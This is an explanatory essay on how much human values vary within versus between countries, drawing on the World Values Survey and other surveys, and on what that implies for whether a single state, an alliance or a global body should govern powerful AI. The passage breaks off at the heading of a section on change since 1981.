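# How human values vary within and between countries, and what this means for who controls AI

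## The question, and how variation is divided within and between countries

Values are what people hold to be good, right or important, such as family, religious faith, personal freedom or obedience to elders. Social scientists compare them by asking samples of people in many countries the same questions. National averages differ, sometimes greatly. For example, religion matters far more to the typical Indonesian than to the typical Chinese person. But on most questions, differences between people in the same country account for much more of the total variation than differences between national averages.

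That finding bears on who should control AI, meaning who should choose the purposes that the most powerful systems serve. The technical methods for restraining those systems are a separate matter. Control could rest with one state, with a democratic alliance (a group of democracies that holds it jointly), or with bodies that include all of humanity, such as an assembly with members from every country. If nearly all variation in values lay between countries, a single state would contain little of it, and an alliance of similar countries would contain slightly more. If nearly all of it lay within countries, the people of one large state would already hold most of it, and further members would add little. Both cases concern the values a population holds, and leave open whether those values reach the people who make the decisions.

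Variety among the people who control AI could be good or bad, and *The value of moral diversity* sets out considerations on both sides. The essay comes from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very capable AI, and concerns power holders, meaning people whose values have a real effect on the use of AI and of the resources it yields. Power holders with different values can engage in moral trade, a bargain in which each side gives up what matters less to it for what matters more. They may also reflect better on their own values if they have to argue with equals than if they rule alone among flatterers. And a larger, more varied group is more likely to include somebody with a rare moral insight. But variety also makes conflict more likely and coordination harder, and it raises the odds that one member wants to destroy what the others care about. The essay also models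 the value of diversity, treating power holders as about as different from each other as two random living people. The author grants that real power holders would usually be more alike. Survey data can help settle how much more alike they would be if they all came from one country, or from a dozen democracies.

### The World Values Survey

Much of the evidence comes from the World Values Survey, a series of national surveys run by a worldwide network of social scientists. It grew out of the European Values Study. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart of the University of Michigan and his team started the World Values Survey in 1981, according to *World Values Survey*, an entry in the International Household Survey Network's catalogue, and it has since reached more than 120 countries and territories. The survey is carried out in waves, and the seven completed waves are officially dated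 1981–1984, 1990–1994, 1995–1998, 1999–2004, 2005–2009, 2010–2014 and 2017–2022. The first wave covered 20 countries and about 25,000 respondents, according to *Values Change the World*, an early World Values Survey brochure.

Wave 7 had 97,220 respondents in 66 countries and territories, fewer than the 80 the organisers had hoped for. The *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*, from the German data archive GESIS, combines it with the European Values Study of the same years and covers 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories. The interviews span a longer period than the label "2017–2022" suggests. American respondents answered in April and May 2017 and Indian respondents in June and July 2023, so any change in people's views over those six years, including changes caused by the pandemic, appears in the data as a difference between the United States and India.

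*World Values Survey Wave 7 (2017-2022) Cross-National Data-Set WVS7v6.0.0*, by Haerpfer, Inglehart and colleagues, describes the sampling rules. The target population is everyone aged 18 or over living in a private household in the country, whatever their citizenship, so the samples represent residents rather than voters. Each national team had to reach an effective sample of 1,200 people, or 1,000 where the population is under two million, or 1,500 in very large and diverse countries such as China and the United States. An effective sample of 1,200 gives estimates as precise as those from 1,200 people picked purely at random, so teams that interview people in clusters, such as villages, need more interviews to reach it. Teams also had to translate the questionnaire into every language spoken by at least 15% of the population. In India only Hindi meets that threshold, and GESIS lists it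 as the only language of the Indian interviews. People who speak no Hindi were probably not interviewed, in which case the Indian data understate how much Indians differ.

Most interviews take place face to face, and the questions come in several formats. In the wave 7 master questionnaire of the World Values Survey, respondents first rate six areas of life, including family, work, politics and religion, from "very important" to "not at all important". They then choose up to five qualities that children should learn at home, from a list that includes independence, obedience, imagination and religious faith. For other questions, they agree or disagree with a statement or choose a number from 1 to 10.

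The name of the survey suggests that all this measures one thing. It is safer to keep four things apart:

- Broad values are general priorities, such as how much religion matters in a person's life or whether children should learn obedience.
- Moral judgements concern particular acts, for example whether abortion or divorce is ever justifiable.
- Political attitudes are views about institutions and policies. The wave 7 questionnaire has many, including confidence in the courts and whether employers should favour nationals over immigrants when jobs are scarce.
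- Preferences, in the economist's sense, are the terms on which someone trades one outcome for another: a smaller sum today against a larger one next year, a safe payment against a gamble, money kept against money given to a stranger. Economists mostly measure these in other surveys, with hypothetical or real choices.

Two people can call family very important and still disagree completely about whether homosexual couples make good parents. A result about broad values therefore does not carry over to moral judgements, and each of the four needs its own evidence.

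Answers to one question in the 2017 American survey illustrate how much people in the same country can differ. Respondents rated homosexuality from 1 ("never justifiable") to 10 ("always justifiable"). In the raw counts from IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024), 17.1% chose 1, 16.6% chose 5 and 34.8% chose 10. These counts are not weighted to match the American population, so they describe only the respondents. The variance of the ratings, which is their average squared distance from the mean, is about 11.6. That is more than half of the largest variance possible on this scale, 20.25, which would need half the respondents at each extreme.

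Wave 7 of the World Values Survey is still the most recent worldwide picture, although wave 8 is under way. Wave 8 began in January 2024 with Canada and Thailand. The World Values Survey (2025) set a target of more than 80 countries and called for researchers to lead surveys in Central America, sub-Saharan Africa, South-East Asia and the Middle East. The planners meant to repeat about 60% of the earlier questionnaire and give the rest to new topics, according to the International Political Science Association (IPSA) notice *New Topics for Inclusion into the World Values Survey-8 (2023-2026) Questionnaire*. Some countries have finished. Riksbankens Jubileumsfond's *Tracking the Pulse of the People* reports that the South African team has handed over its data, and WVS Indonesia's *The World Values Survey* gives a sample of 2,306 Indonesians. But in April 2026 the World Values Survey's data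 pages still stopped at wave 7. Europe is further behind. European Values Study's *Survey 2026* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists several countries doing fieldwork and many others due to start in 2026 and 2027.

### Splitting the variance

Suppose every answer to a question is a number. For a yes/no question, let yes be 1 and no be 0. Some of the variance in the pooled answers of all countries arises because country averages differ, and the rest because people differ from the average of their own country. The two parts add up exactly:

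V = Σ wⱼ(mⱼ − m)² + Σ wⱼvⱼ

Here V is the total variance, m is the average over everybody, mⱼ is the average in country j, vⱼ is the variance among the people of country j, and wⱼ is the weight of country j, with the weights adding up to 1. The first sum is the between-country variance and the second is the within-country variance. Dividing each by V gives the between-country and within-country shares. The within-country share also includes measurement error, because misheard questions and careless replies add to the recorded differences among people in the same country.

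Suppose two countries have equal populations. In the first, 60% of people say yes to some question, and in the second, 40% do. The overall share who say yes, m, is 0.5. The variance of a yes/no answer is the share of yes times the share of no, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each country's average is 0.1 from the overall average, so the between-country variance is 0.1² = 0.01. The variance within each country is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The between-country share of the total variance is therefore 0.01 / 0.25, or 4%, and the other 96% is within countries.

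The between-country share is only 4%, even though the two countries' majorities disagree, partly because variance uses squared distances, which shrinks modest gaps. The same split can be described using pairwise disagreement, the chance that two random people give different answers. On a yes/no question, this is twice the variance. Two random people from the combined population disagree 50% of the time, compared with 48% if they come from the same country and 52% if they come from different countries. The between-country share is the proportion by which disagreement falls when both people come from the same country, and a fall from 50% to 48% is a fall of 4%. Pairwise disagreement also works for answers with no natural order, such as a choice among several religions, where an average would be meaningless.

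The table extends the example to wider gaps. In each row, the two countries have equal populations, and half of all people across the two say yes.

| Yes in the two countries | Between-country share | Disagreement within a country | Disagreement across the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 4% | 48% | 52% |
| 70% and 30% | 16% | 42% | 58% |
| 80% and 20% | 36% | 32% | 68% |
| 90% and 10% | 64% | 18% | 82% |

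The between-country share exceeds the within-country share only when the gap between countries is wider than 80% against 20%. So countries can differ enough for anyone to notice in a newspaper poll even when the between-country share is small.

The result also depends on how countries are weighted. Equal weights make Andorra count as much as China, while population weights make China and India dominate. Suppose the first country in the example has nine times as many people as the second. The gap in opinion is still 20 points, but the between-country share drops from 4% to about 1.5%, because 90% of people now live in one country. Equal weights suit comparisons of cultures, but population weights are better for estimating how much of humanity's variety a state or an alliance would hold, because they count each person equally.

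Researchers usually report the split as an intraclass correlation, a standard estimate of the between-country share that runs from 0 to 1. The model treats each answer as the sum of an overall average, a deviation shared by everyone in the country, and a personal deviation. The intraclass correlation is the variance of the country deviations divided by the combined variance of the country and personal deviations. It is also the correlation between the answers of two people from the same country. In the 60/40 example, that correlation is 0.04. If we pick one of the two countries at random and ask two of its people, and the first says yes, the chance that the second says yes rises from 50% to 52%.

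Sample averages differ from true averages by chance, which makes countries look more different than they are. With 1,200 people per country, this noise adds only about 0.0002 to a between-country variance of 0.01, and the usual formulas subtract it. Those formulas also treat the countries in the data as a sample from a larger set. This raises the estimate for the 60/40 example, which has only two countries, from 4% to nearly 8%, but it makes little difference with sixty countries.

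A well-known statistic from the World Values Survey is easy to confuse with this one. Inglehart and his colleagues place countries on a map with two axes, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression values. *Values Change the World* reports that the two axes explain more than 70% of the cross-national variance on key questions, which is a share of the variation between countries only. The map plots one point per country, so it doesn't show how much people within a country differ.

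The between-country share does not show which views exist in a country. A conviction held by one person in 10,000 adds almost nothing to the variance of any question, and a random sample of 1,200 people has an 89% chance of including nobody who holds it. Two countries could therefore look nearly identical in the data even if one of them lacked some rare moral outlook. This is a serious limitation for anyone who thinks rare outlooks matter among power holders.

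The between-country share also doesn't show how common a view is. If 9.4% of people say yes in one country and 0.6% in another of equal size, the share is again about 4%, even though the view is some fifteen times as common in the first country and held by only a small minority in both. The share is also 4% when 60% say yes in one country and 40% in the other, but then a referendum would pass in the first and fail in the second.

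## Surveys of broad values and preferences

Most surveys of broad values use a model by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. It sorts values into ten types: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. Schwartz arranged them in a circle. People who care strongly about one type usually also care about its neighbours, and care less about the types on the opposite side. For example, people who value security highly tend to value stimulation less.

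People in different countries rank these types similarly, according to the review of earlier work in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018). In more than 50 countries, people give the most importance to benevolence (helpfulness, honesty, loyalty), universalism (equality, social justice, protecting the environment) and self-direction, and the least to tradition and power. These rankings are based on averages, so they don't show how much individuals differ from them.

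### Agreement on Schwartz's values

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, used three datasets to examine how values vary within and between countries. In the Schwartz Value Survey, 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries rated values as guiding principles in their lives. In the Portrait Values Questionnaire, 42,359 people in representative samples from 19 European countries read short descriptions of a person and judged how similar they were to that person. The World Values Survey covered 84,887 people in representative samples from 62 countries. The three surveys measure values differently, so a pattern that appears in all of them is unlikely to come from the wording of one questionnaire.

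Fischer and Schwartz found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most, and rejected strong claims that culture determines values. Hanel and colleagues estimated that country of origin explains an average of 2–12% of individual differences in values.

A low between-country share of variation can mean that nearly everybody in the world holds a value, or that people disagree about it within every country. Fischer and Schwartz found high importance and high agreement everywhere for values associated with autonomy, relatedness (close ties with others) and competence. These values would be common in any large population, so little variety in them would be lost if all of the world's power holders came from one country. Those power holders would probably still care about friends and about running their own lives.

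Conformity values, such as obedience and self-discipline, were the only ones whose pattern made them good candidates for marking a culture. Many psychologists define a culture as a system of shared meanings. On that definition, a value marks a culture only if the people inside it agree with each other and differ from the people outside. Benevolence does not qualify because people in other countries agree about it too, nor does any value that people within each country disagree about. Conformity may fit because it concerns other people's expectations, which a person mostly learns from those nearby, but the survey results do not establish the reason. Fischer and Schwartz also ruled out two habits of answering that might have explained their results: judging oneself against one's compatriots, and using the rating scale in a way typical of one's country.

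Schwartz argued in 2014 that people can share a national culture even if they hold very different values. On his account, culture lies outside individuals, in institutions such as schools, laws and firms, and in the pressures and expectations that people meet there. Each person responds to those pressures according to their own temperament and experience. Researchers can still infer the culture from national averages, because personal deviations mostly cancel out in a large sample. Suppose that country accounts for only 5% of the variance in some value, and personal differences for the other 95%. In averages of 1,000 random people per country, the variance from personal differences shrinks a thousandfold, to about 0.1% of the original total, while the country's 5% is unchanged. About 98% of the variance in those averages then reflects real differences between countries.

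On Schwartz's account, a survey of citizens would capture only part of the culture that a state controlling AI would bring to it. The state's ministries, courts and companies might all favor the same values even if its people held nearly the full range of human values. But this account is a theory about where culture is located, and a low between-country share of the variation in values is equally compatible with the simpler view that national cultures are weak.

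People who agree on abstract values can also disagree about what those values require. Research cited by Hanel and colleagues found that Turkish people value equality as much as other Europeans do, but support gender equality less strongly. In their own first study, Hanel and colleagues asked 630 people at universities in north-east Brazil, south-west India and south Wales to describe situations in which particular values mattered, and to say who would do what. Each person considered four of 23 values. The behaviours they described differed between the three places in several meaningful ways, and also varied a lot within each. In a second study, 677 participants could match behaviours to the right values, even behaviours that only people from another country had thought of. So people in different countries seem to understand a value in the same way, but think of different examples first.

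The comparison is loose because Brazilian answers were usually more than twice as long as Indian ones, and the researchers struggled to interpret some of the Indian responses. Still, the people who control AI would have to decide particular cases, and two populations that both rate equality highly could give an AI system quite different instructions about how to apply it.

### Work values and the trouble with sample averages

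Research on management mostly uses a different model, which the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede built from surveys mainly of IBM employees. It has four main dimensions. Power distance is how far people accept inequality of power as normal. Individualism is how far they act as individuals rather than as members of a group. Masculinity, in Hofstede's sense, is how far they put achievement and competition above care for others and quality of life. Uncertainty avoidance is how nervous unclear or unpredictable situations make them.

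Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, pooled 558 studies that had measured these dimensions, including 120 doctoral dissertations. They sorted the samples into 32 countries or regions, treating the Arab countries, for example, as one region. Differences between countries accounted for 16% to 21% of the variance, depending on the dimension.

Earlier estimates of how much variance country accounts for, cited by Taras and colleagues, range from 1% to 30%. Hofstede acknowledged that country accounted for just 4.2% of the variance in answers to his survey. Barry Gerhart and Meiyu Fang re-analysed his data in 2005 and got 1–7% for the questions behind his dimensions. But in 2010 Steel and Taras, who also combined many studies, got 10–30%.

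Much of the gap probably arises because Hofstede's 4.2% is based on individuals' answers, while each data point in Taras and colleagues' analysis is the average of a whole sample, such as the nurses in one study or the students in another. Averaging removes most of the differences among people in the same sample but not the differences between countries, so countries account for a larger share of the variation that remains.

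An invented example shows how much averaging can raise the between-country share of variance. Suppose the variance in individual answers is 100 units, of which 4 come from differences between countries, 16 from differences between samples within a country, and 80 from differences among people in the same sample. The between-country share is 4%. Now replace every sample of 100 people with its average. The 80 units shrink to 0.8, because averaging over 100 people divides that part of the variance by 100, and the other two parts stay the same. The between-country share becomes 4 / 20.8, or about 19%. Hofstede's 4.2% and the 16–21% of Taras and colleagues could therefore both be accurate.

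For individuals, 16–21% is probably too high. The team merged some countries into regions, and they rescaled the scores separately for each questionnaire, which erases some real differences if different countries tend to use different questionnaires. Both choices push the estimate down, but their effects would have to be large to offset the averaging. The paper's headline finding, that about 80% of the variation in cultural values lies within countries, is easy to misread because the 80% describes how much samples from the same country differ, and people differ more than samples do.

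Taras and colleagues also tested whether anything groups people by their values better than nationality does. Occupation, split into only seven categories including worker, top manager and student, accounted for about half the variance in power distance. It accounted for less of the variance in masculinity than country did (12.8% against 18.5%), but scored higher on a statistic that adjusts for the number of groups. Age and sex were poor predictors of all four dimensions. The team also used a statistical model to find clusters of samples with similar values. On individualism it found four, which followed personal and national wealth, with poorer people more collectivist and richer people more individualist. They suggest that a lawyer in Manhattan may have work values closer to those of a lawyer in Shanghai than to those of a construction worker a few blocks away.

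The figures for occupation should be discounted for the same reason as those for country. Researchers often recruit an entire sample from one occupation, and averaging the answers then removes the disagreements among the managers or clerks in it. The comparison with national traits such as economic freedom, corruption and unemployment, most of which also account for more of the variance than country does, is even weaker. At any one date, grouping people by their country's economic freedom only combines countries, so it cannot account for more of the variance than grouping them by country. It can appear to do so here because freedom scores change over time and the dataset had already merged some countries.

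The link between wealth and individualism is more believable, since it appears among both individuals and countries. It suggests that an alliance's variety depends on its members' incomes as well as on how many members it has. Ten rich countries would probably add less variety in individualism than ten countries with different income levels. We can't tell from these samples how much less, because the average respondent was 29 years old with 14 years of education, and the samples probably include few poor farmers.

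### Economic preferences

Falk, Becker and colleagues ran the Global Preference Survey, the largest survey of economic preferences, as part of the 2012 Gallup World Poll (*Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, 2018). It reached 80,000 people in 76 countries with about 90% of the world's population. The samples were nationally representative, with a median of 1,000 respondents per country.

The survey measures patience, willingness to take risks, altruism, trust, positive reciprocity (returning favours) and negative reciprocity (punishing unfair treatment or taking revenge for it). Trust is at least partly a belief about other people rather than a preference.

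Experiments with real money are the standard way to measure preferences such as patience, but they are too expensive to run in 76 countries. Falk and colleagues therefore used experiments to choose their survey questions. In Germany, participants made choices with real stakes and answered many differently worded questions about the same preferences. The researchers kept the 12 questions that best predicted the choices, and weighted each by how much it contributed to the prediction. For patience, a series of hypothetical choices got 71% of the weight, and people's ratings of their own willingness to wait got the rest. The team then tried out the questions in 22 countries.

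To measure patience, for example, the survey has respondents choose between a sum today and a larger sum in 12 months. The later sum rises in the next question if they take the money today and falls if they wait. Five such choices sort people into 32 levels of patience. The sums were scaled to each country's median household income to make the stakes feel similar in Haiti and Switzerland.

| Preference | Example of a question | Between-country share |
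|---|---|---|
| Patience | A sum today, or a larger one in 12 months? | 13.5% |
| Altruism | How much of an unexpected 1,000 euros would you donate? | 12.3% |
| Positive reciprocity | How valuable a present would you give a stranger who helped you? | 12.0% |
| Risk taking | A sure payment, or a 50% chance of a set prize? | 9.0% |
| Trust | Do other people have only the best intentions? | 8.2% |
| Negative reciprocity | How willing are you to take revenge for very unjust treatment? | 7.0% |

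The average is about 10%. Measurement error lowers these shares, but Falk and colleagues are confident that the true ones do not exceed 50%.

National averages still differ clearly. For each preference, the highest and lowest national averages were at least one standard deviation (the typical distance of an individual from the world average) apart. Around 80% of the differences between pairs of countries were too large to attribute to chance. The ten most patient populations are all in Western Europe or in the English-speaking countries that Europeans settled, and the ten most willing to take risks are all in the Middle East or Africa.

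Patience illustrates the overlap between regions. The United States, Canada and Australia average 0.73 standard deviations above the world mean, and South America averages 0.21 below it, which is a large gap by the standards of this survey. If patience follows a bell curve with about the same spread in both regions, a random person from the three rich countries is still less patient than a random South American about one time in four. An alliance confined to rich Western democracies would include many impatient people, but it would be more patient on average than humanity as a whole. This could affect how it used AI, for instance in deciding how much to consume now and how much to invest for later generations.

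Adding a person's sex, age and self-rated skill at maths to their country explains only a little more of the variation in preferences. Together, the four accounted for 11–17% of the variance, depending on the preference. When Falk and colleagues replaced countries with smaller regions, usually states or provinces, the figure rose to 17–22%, partly by chance, because averages from small regional samples are noisy. Most of the variation was therefore among people in the same region, even after allowing for their age and sex.

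These results provide new evidence about preferences rather than another measure of broad values. Across 60 countries, average patience in the Global Preference Survey had a correlation of only 0.09 with the share of people in the World Values Survey who said children should learn thrift, even though thrift seems related to patience. For altruism, the correlation with the nearest World Values Survey question was 0.20, which could be due to chance. The correlation for trust was higher, at 0.49. A country's position in one kind of survey is therefore a poor guide to its position in the other, although in both, most of the variance lies within countries.

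### Ethnic and social groups within countries

Differences between ethnic groups might account for much of the variation in values within countries. If so, a country with many ethnic groups would contain more of the world's variety than a country with one. *Culture, Ethnicity and Diversity* (Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg 2015, published in a journal in 2017) tested this in 76 countries, using World Values Survey and European Values Study data from 1981–2008.

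To avoid picking questions that suited them, the three economists used nearly every question on norms, values and attitudes, 808 in total. They defined ethnicity in each country by either ethnic group or language spoken at home, depending on which answer came closer to the standard lists of ethnic groups. In Zambia they used language, because 99% of respondents called themselves black but between them spoke 18 languages. In Venezuela they used ethnic group, because everybody reported speaking Castilian Spanish.

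Ethnicity predicts people's answers, but only weakly. Among people of the same age, sex, education and income, ethnicity made a statistically significant difference to 43% of the questions in the average country, compared with the 5% expected by chance. The figure was 67% in South Asia, 62% in sub-Saharan Africa and 17% in Latin America. With around 1,500 respondents per country, the surveys could detect small differences, and only about 1–2% of the variance within a country was between its ethnic groups. When Desmet and colleagues compared countries instead, the share of variance between groups was about five times as large, or very roughly 5–10%.

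They also measured the diversity of values in each country by how much pairs of people disagreed, averaged over the questions. This had no correlation with ethnic diversity, so a state can't claim to represent more of humanity's values just because its people come from many ethnic groups. Richer countries tended to have more diverse values and less overlap between values and ethnicity. That counts slightly in favour of a rich state or alliance if the aim is to include varied values, but it is only a correlation and doesn't show which values the poorer countries would have added.

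Varied values need not lead to conflict. Countries with more diverse values were no more prone to civil war, and possibly less so. War was more likely where values differed by ethnic group. Civil wars are very different from disputes in a committee that governs AI. But if the same mechanism applies, a body made up of national delegations would be at greater risk of conflict than an equally varied group drawn from one population, because values are more closely tied to country than to ethnic group.

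Other social divisions also explain little, at least in the United States. In *The Cultural Divide* (2021), Desmet and Wacziarg used the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, to compare groups along 11 lines, including sex, religion, ethnic origin, income and region. From 1972 to 2016, differences between groups made up a very small part of the variation in Americans' values, so whichever of these lines is used, most disagreement was between people in the same group. The differences between groups shrank until the late 1990s and then grew, but remained small.

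Much of this evidence is more than ten years old. *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024) found that national averages have moved apart since 1981, while disagreement within countries has risen in some and fallen in others, with no general trend. It measured disagreement by how far people's ratings fall from their own country's average. The share of variation that lies between countries could therefore be somewhat higher today than the older data suggest.

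### Why the shares differ

The table collects the estimates of the between-country share.

| Source | What people answered about | One data point is | Between-country share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanel and colleagues, from earlier research | Schwartz's values | A person | 2–12% on average |
| Hofstede | Work values | A person | 4.2% |
| Gerhart and Fang | Work values (Hofstede's data) | A person | 1–7% |
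| Steel and Taras | Work values | Mostly a sample average | 10–30% |
| Taras and colleagues | Work values | A sample average | 16–21% |
| Falk and colleagues | Economic preferences | A person | 7–13.5% |
| Desmet and colleagues | Norms, values and attitudes | A person | Roughly 5–10% |

Estimates based on sample averages are the highest, as expected, and the least useful for judging how much individuals differ. Every estimate based on individuals is below 14%.

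Combining several questions into one score cancels part of the measurement error, which raises the between-country share of the variation. This may be one reason why the economic preferences, most of which combine two or three measures, have a higher between-country share than Hofstede's single questions.

Who is surveyed also matters, but the effect is harder to predict. Employees of one company resemble each other both within a country, which makes each country look more uniform, and across countries, which makes the countries look more alike. Representative samples avoid both problems. The choice of countries has a more obvious effect, since 19 European countries differ less from each other than 76 countries from every continent do.

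None of the individual-level estimates weights countries by population. In the Global Preference Survey, for example, China and India had about 2,500 respondents each and most other countries about 1,000. Weighting by population could raise or lower the share, depending on how far the Chinese and Indian averages are from those of other countries.

The share of variation between countries also depends on the subject. Even within one survey, it is almost twice as large for patience as for revenge. Most of the questions behind these estimates concern general priorities, work or money, but countries differ more on sexual and religious morality.

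## Surveys of contested moral and political questions

Differences between countries account for roughly a quarter to a third of the variation in people's answers about religion and sex. This is about twice the share for patience, the economic preference on which countries differ most. Countries differ less on other contested subjects, including democracy and the role of women, than they do on religion and sex.

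Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025) give the broadest set of figures in *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"*. They calculated the intraclass correlation for each of 243 questions from wave 7 of the World Values Survey, which 87,882 people in 59 countries answered, and averaged the results by subject. They grouped the questions once by the survey's own sections and once by seven subjects, into which 20 English-speaking graduates sorted them. In the table, the rows for trust and children's qualities use the survey's sections, and the others use the graduates' sorting.

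| Subject | Average between-country share |
|---|---|
| Sexuality | 31% |
| Religion | 26% |
| Migration | 17% |
| Corruption | 17% |
| Economy | 13% |
| Trust | 11% |
| Science and technology | 9% |
| Qualities that children should learn | Under 10% |

If 78% of people said yes in one country and 22% in another of equal size, 31% of the variation in answers would be between the countries. If the figures were 65% and 35%, the share would be 9%. No question had a share above 50%, so even on sex and religion most of the variation is among people of the same country.

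The corruption figure is probably weak evidence about values. Many of those questions are about how much bribery people see around them, and bribery is more common in some countries than in others.

Obedience is in the group of questions about qualities that children should learn, on which countries differ relatively little on average. Palikot and colleagues also count democracy and gender among the subjects on which countries are relatively similar, though people within a country often disagree about them, for example about the role of women. Answers about democracy are harder to interpret, because two people can both favour it and have quite different institutions in mind, much as Turks and other Europeans rate equality alike but differ over equality between the sexes. A group average can also hide large differences on a single question. For example, support for a strong leader who ignores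 parliament could vary far more between countries than support for democracy in general.

Serrano Montilla and colleagues (2020) used World Values Survey answers from 81,516 people in 54 countries to study who thinks it is justifiable for a man to beat his partner. Differences between countries accounted for about 16% of the variation in individuals' answers, a larger share than for any of the economic preferences.

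All these shares depend on which countries take part. Palikot and colleagues added the European Values Study, which brought the total to 88 countries and gave Europe much more weight. Questions with a high share before the addition tended to have a high share after it, but the correlation was only 0.60.

### How far apart two countries can be

A worldwide between-country share averages over many pairs of countries, some of which differ much more than others. Nigeria and Nicaragua have similar incomes per person, but in wave 7, 89% of Nigerians and 33% of Nicaraguans said they would object to having a gay neighbour. If the two countries had equal populations, the between-country share for this question would be 33%. Two random Nigerians disagree about it 20% of the time, two random Nicaraguans 44%, and a Nigerian and a Nicaraguan 63%.

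National averages alone can give a minimum for the between-country share of the variance, even on questions with more than two answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the variance within a country with average m is at most m(1 − m), which it reaches only if everyone chooses 0 or 1. In *Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated?*, Malka, Lelkes and Soto list national averages on several such scales. On sexual morality, where 1 is the strict end, Algeria averaged 0.94 in 2002 and Andorra averaged 0.27 in 2005. If the two countries are weighted equally, the between-country share is at least 47%, and probably well over half, because many people choose answers between the endpoints. But on immigration the same two countries averaged 0.42 and 0.39, so the difference between them would account for almost none of the variance.

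These figures are old and the pair is extreme, but they show that calling two populations similar or different makes little sense without naming the question. One state could stand in for the other quite well on immigration but very poorly on sex.

### The Inglehart–Welzel map

Ronald Inglehart and the political scientist Christian Welzel built the best-known map of national differences in values from about ten survey questions. It places countries on two scales, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression values.

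A country lies towards the traditional end of the first axis if many of its people say that God is very important in their lives, take strong pride in their nation, want more respect for authority and think abortion is never justifiable. It also scores as more traditional if they want children to learn obedience and faith more than independence and determination. A country lies towards the survival end of the second axis if many of its people put economic and physical security ahead of having a say, describe themselves as unhappy, would not sign a petition, distrust strangers and think homosexuality is never justifiable.

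Inglehart and Welzel used factor analysis to find groups of questions whose averages rise and fall together from country to country, rather than choosing the groups in advance. In countries where God matters a great deal to people, they also tend to be proud of their nation and to oppose abortion, so one score can summarise all three. Each question is weighted by how closely it follows its group, and the weighted sum is the country's score on that axis. Western nations tend to combine secular values with self-expression, which *Cultural prerequisites of socioeconomic development* describes as unprecedented.

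The map over-represents questions on which countries disagree. It includes questions about God, abortion and homosexuality but omits the importance of family, which people nearly everywhere rate highly. So the distances on the map exaggerate how much countries' values differ overall.

The map shows only averages, so it also doesn't show how much populations overlap. Suppose an axis has a between-country share of 26%, as religion does in the table above, and answers follow a bell curve with the same spread in every country. Take one country that is more secular than about five-sixths of all countries and another that is more religious than about five-sixths. They would be far apart on the map, with two-thirds of the world's countries between them. Yet if one person were picked at random from each, the person from the religious country would be the more secular of the two about one time in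 five.

Simpler charts also lose information. Our World in Data's *Share of people who think homosexuality is never or rarely justified* (2025) shows the percentage of people in each country who answer from 1 to 4 on the ten-point scale. Two countries with the same percentage would look the same even if everyone in that group answered 4 in one country and 1 in the other, though a compromise would be much easier to reach in the first.

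Education accounts for some of the overlap between populations. LSE's *Higher education linked to Western cultural values worldwide* (2026) describes an analysis by Cindel White and Michael Muthukrishna of nearly 270,000 people. Around the world, people with more education tended to hold values closer to those of Western Europe and rich English-speaking countries. A graduate in a traditional country may therefore be closer to the Western corner of the map than their country is. An assembly of highly educated delegates from every country could also contain less variety of values than the map suggests.

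### Moral foundations between countries and between left and right

The questions so far ask about particular acts and institutions. Moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others developed, concerns the intuitions behind such judgements. In its current form it has six foundations:

- care, which is concern about suffering
- equality, which is the wish that people be treated alike or end up with the same
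- proportionality, which is the wish that rewards match what people contribute
- loyalty to one's family, group or country
- respect for authority and tradition
- purity, which covers chastity, self-restraint and the sense that some things are sacred.

An earlier version had a single fairness foundation instead of separate ones for equality and proportionality. PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* explains that researchers called care and fairness "individualizing" because they protect individuals, and called loyalty, authority and purity "binding" because they hold groups together.

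In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Mohammad Atari, Haidt and colleagues developed a new questionnaire for the six foundations and used it in 25 countries. Atari and Haidt summarise the results in *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community*, an essay for the survey's British team. People in WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) countries gave the least weight to purity and loyalty, which mattered substantially more in Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Morocco.

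People within the same country also differ over purity and loyalty. Progressives prioritize care and especially equality. Conservatives regard all six foundations as important, and rate loyalty, authority and purity substantially higher than progressives do. Both groups value proportionality, the foundation concerned with merit and effort. Atari and Haidt call the gaps between and within countries substantial but do not measure them on one scale, so we can't tell from their essay whether an American conservative's values are closer to those of an American progressive or a typical Moroccan.

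The evidence does suggest that a Western alliance would include many people who care about purity and loyalty, most of them conservatives. It is less clear whether they could speak for Moroccans who care about the same things. An American patriot and a Moroccan patriot may score identically on loyalty but want opposite outcomes in a dispute between their countries, because each is loyal to their own. Two people can also both value purity but disagree about which acts are impure.

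Atari and colleagues also found that the foundations formed two separate clusters in the United States but only one in Morocco. Moroccans who score high on some foundations tend to score high on the rest, whereas Americans who score high on one cluster need not score high on the other. Two populations could therefore have much the same range of answers to every question but differ in which combinations of answers are common. Calculating the between-country share of variation one question at a time misses this difference.

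The results of an early test of the questionnaire, with 840 participants in the United States and India, can be roughly compared with the other figures in this section. For two groups of equal size whose averages are d standard deviations apart, the share of variance that lies between the groups is d² / (d² + 4).

| Statement | Gap, in standard deviations | Between-country share |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone should have equal opportunities in life | 0.04 | Under 0.1% |
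| In a fair society, people who work harder should end up richer | 0.42 | 4% |
| I try to make sure everyone gets what they deserve | 0.63 | 9% |
| The world would be better if everyone made the same amount of money | 0.72 | 11% |

On the 15 statements about care, the largest gap was 0.34, a share of about 3%. Americans and Indians differed over equal incomes but hardly at all over equal opportunities. The Indian participants agreed more than the Americans that incomes should be equal, and also that harder workers should end up richer. Some of them may see no conflict between the two. Others may tend to agree with any statement, although Americans agreed slightly more with several of the statements about care. The researchers ran this test to choose good questions, and it is a weak basis for claims about either nation.

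### Change since 1981

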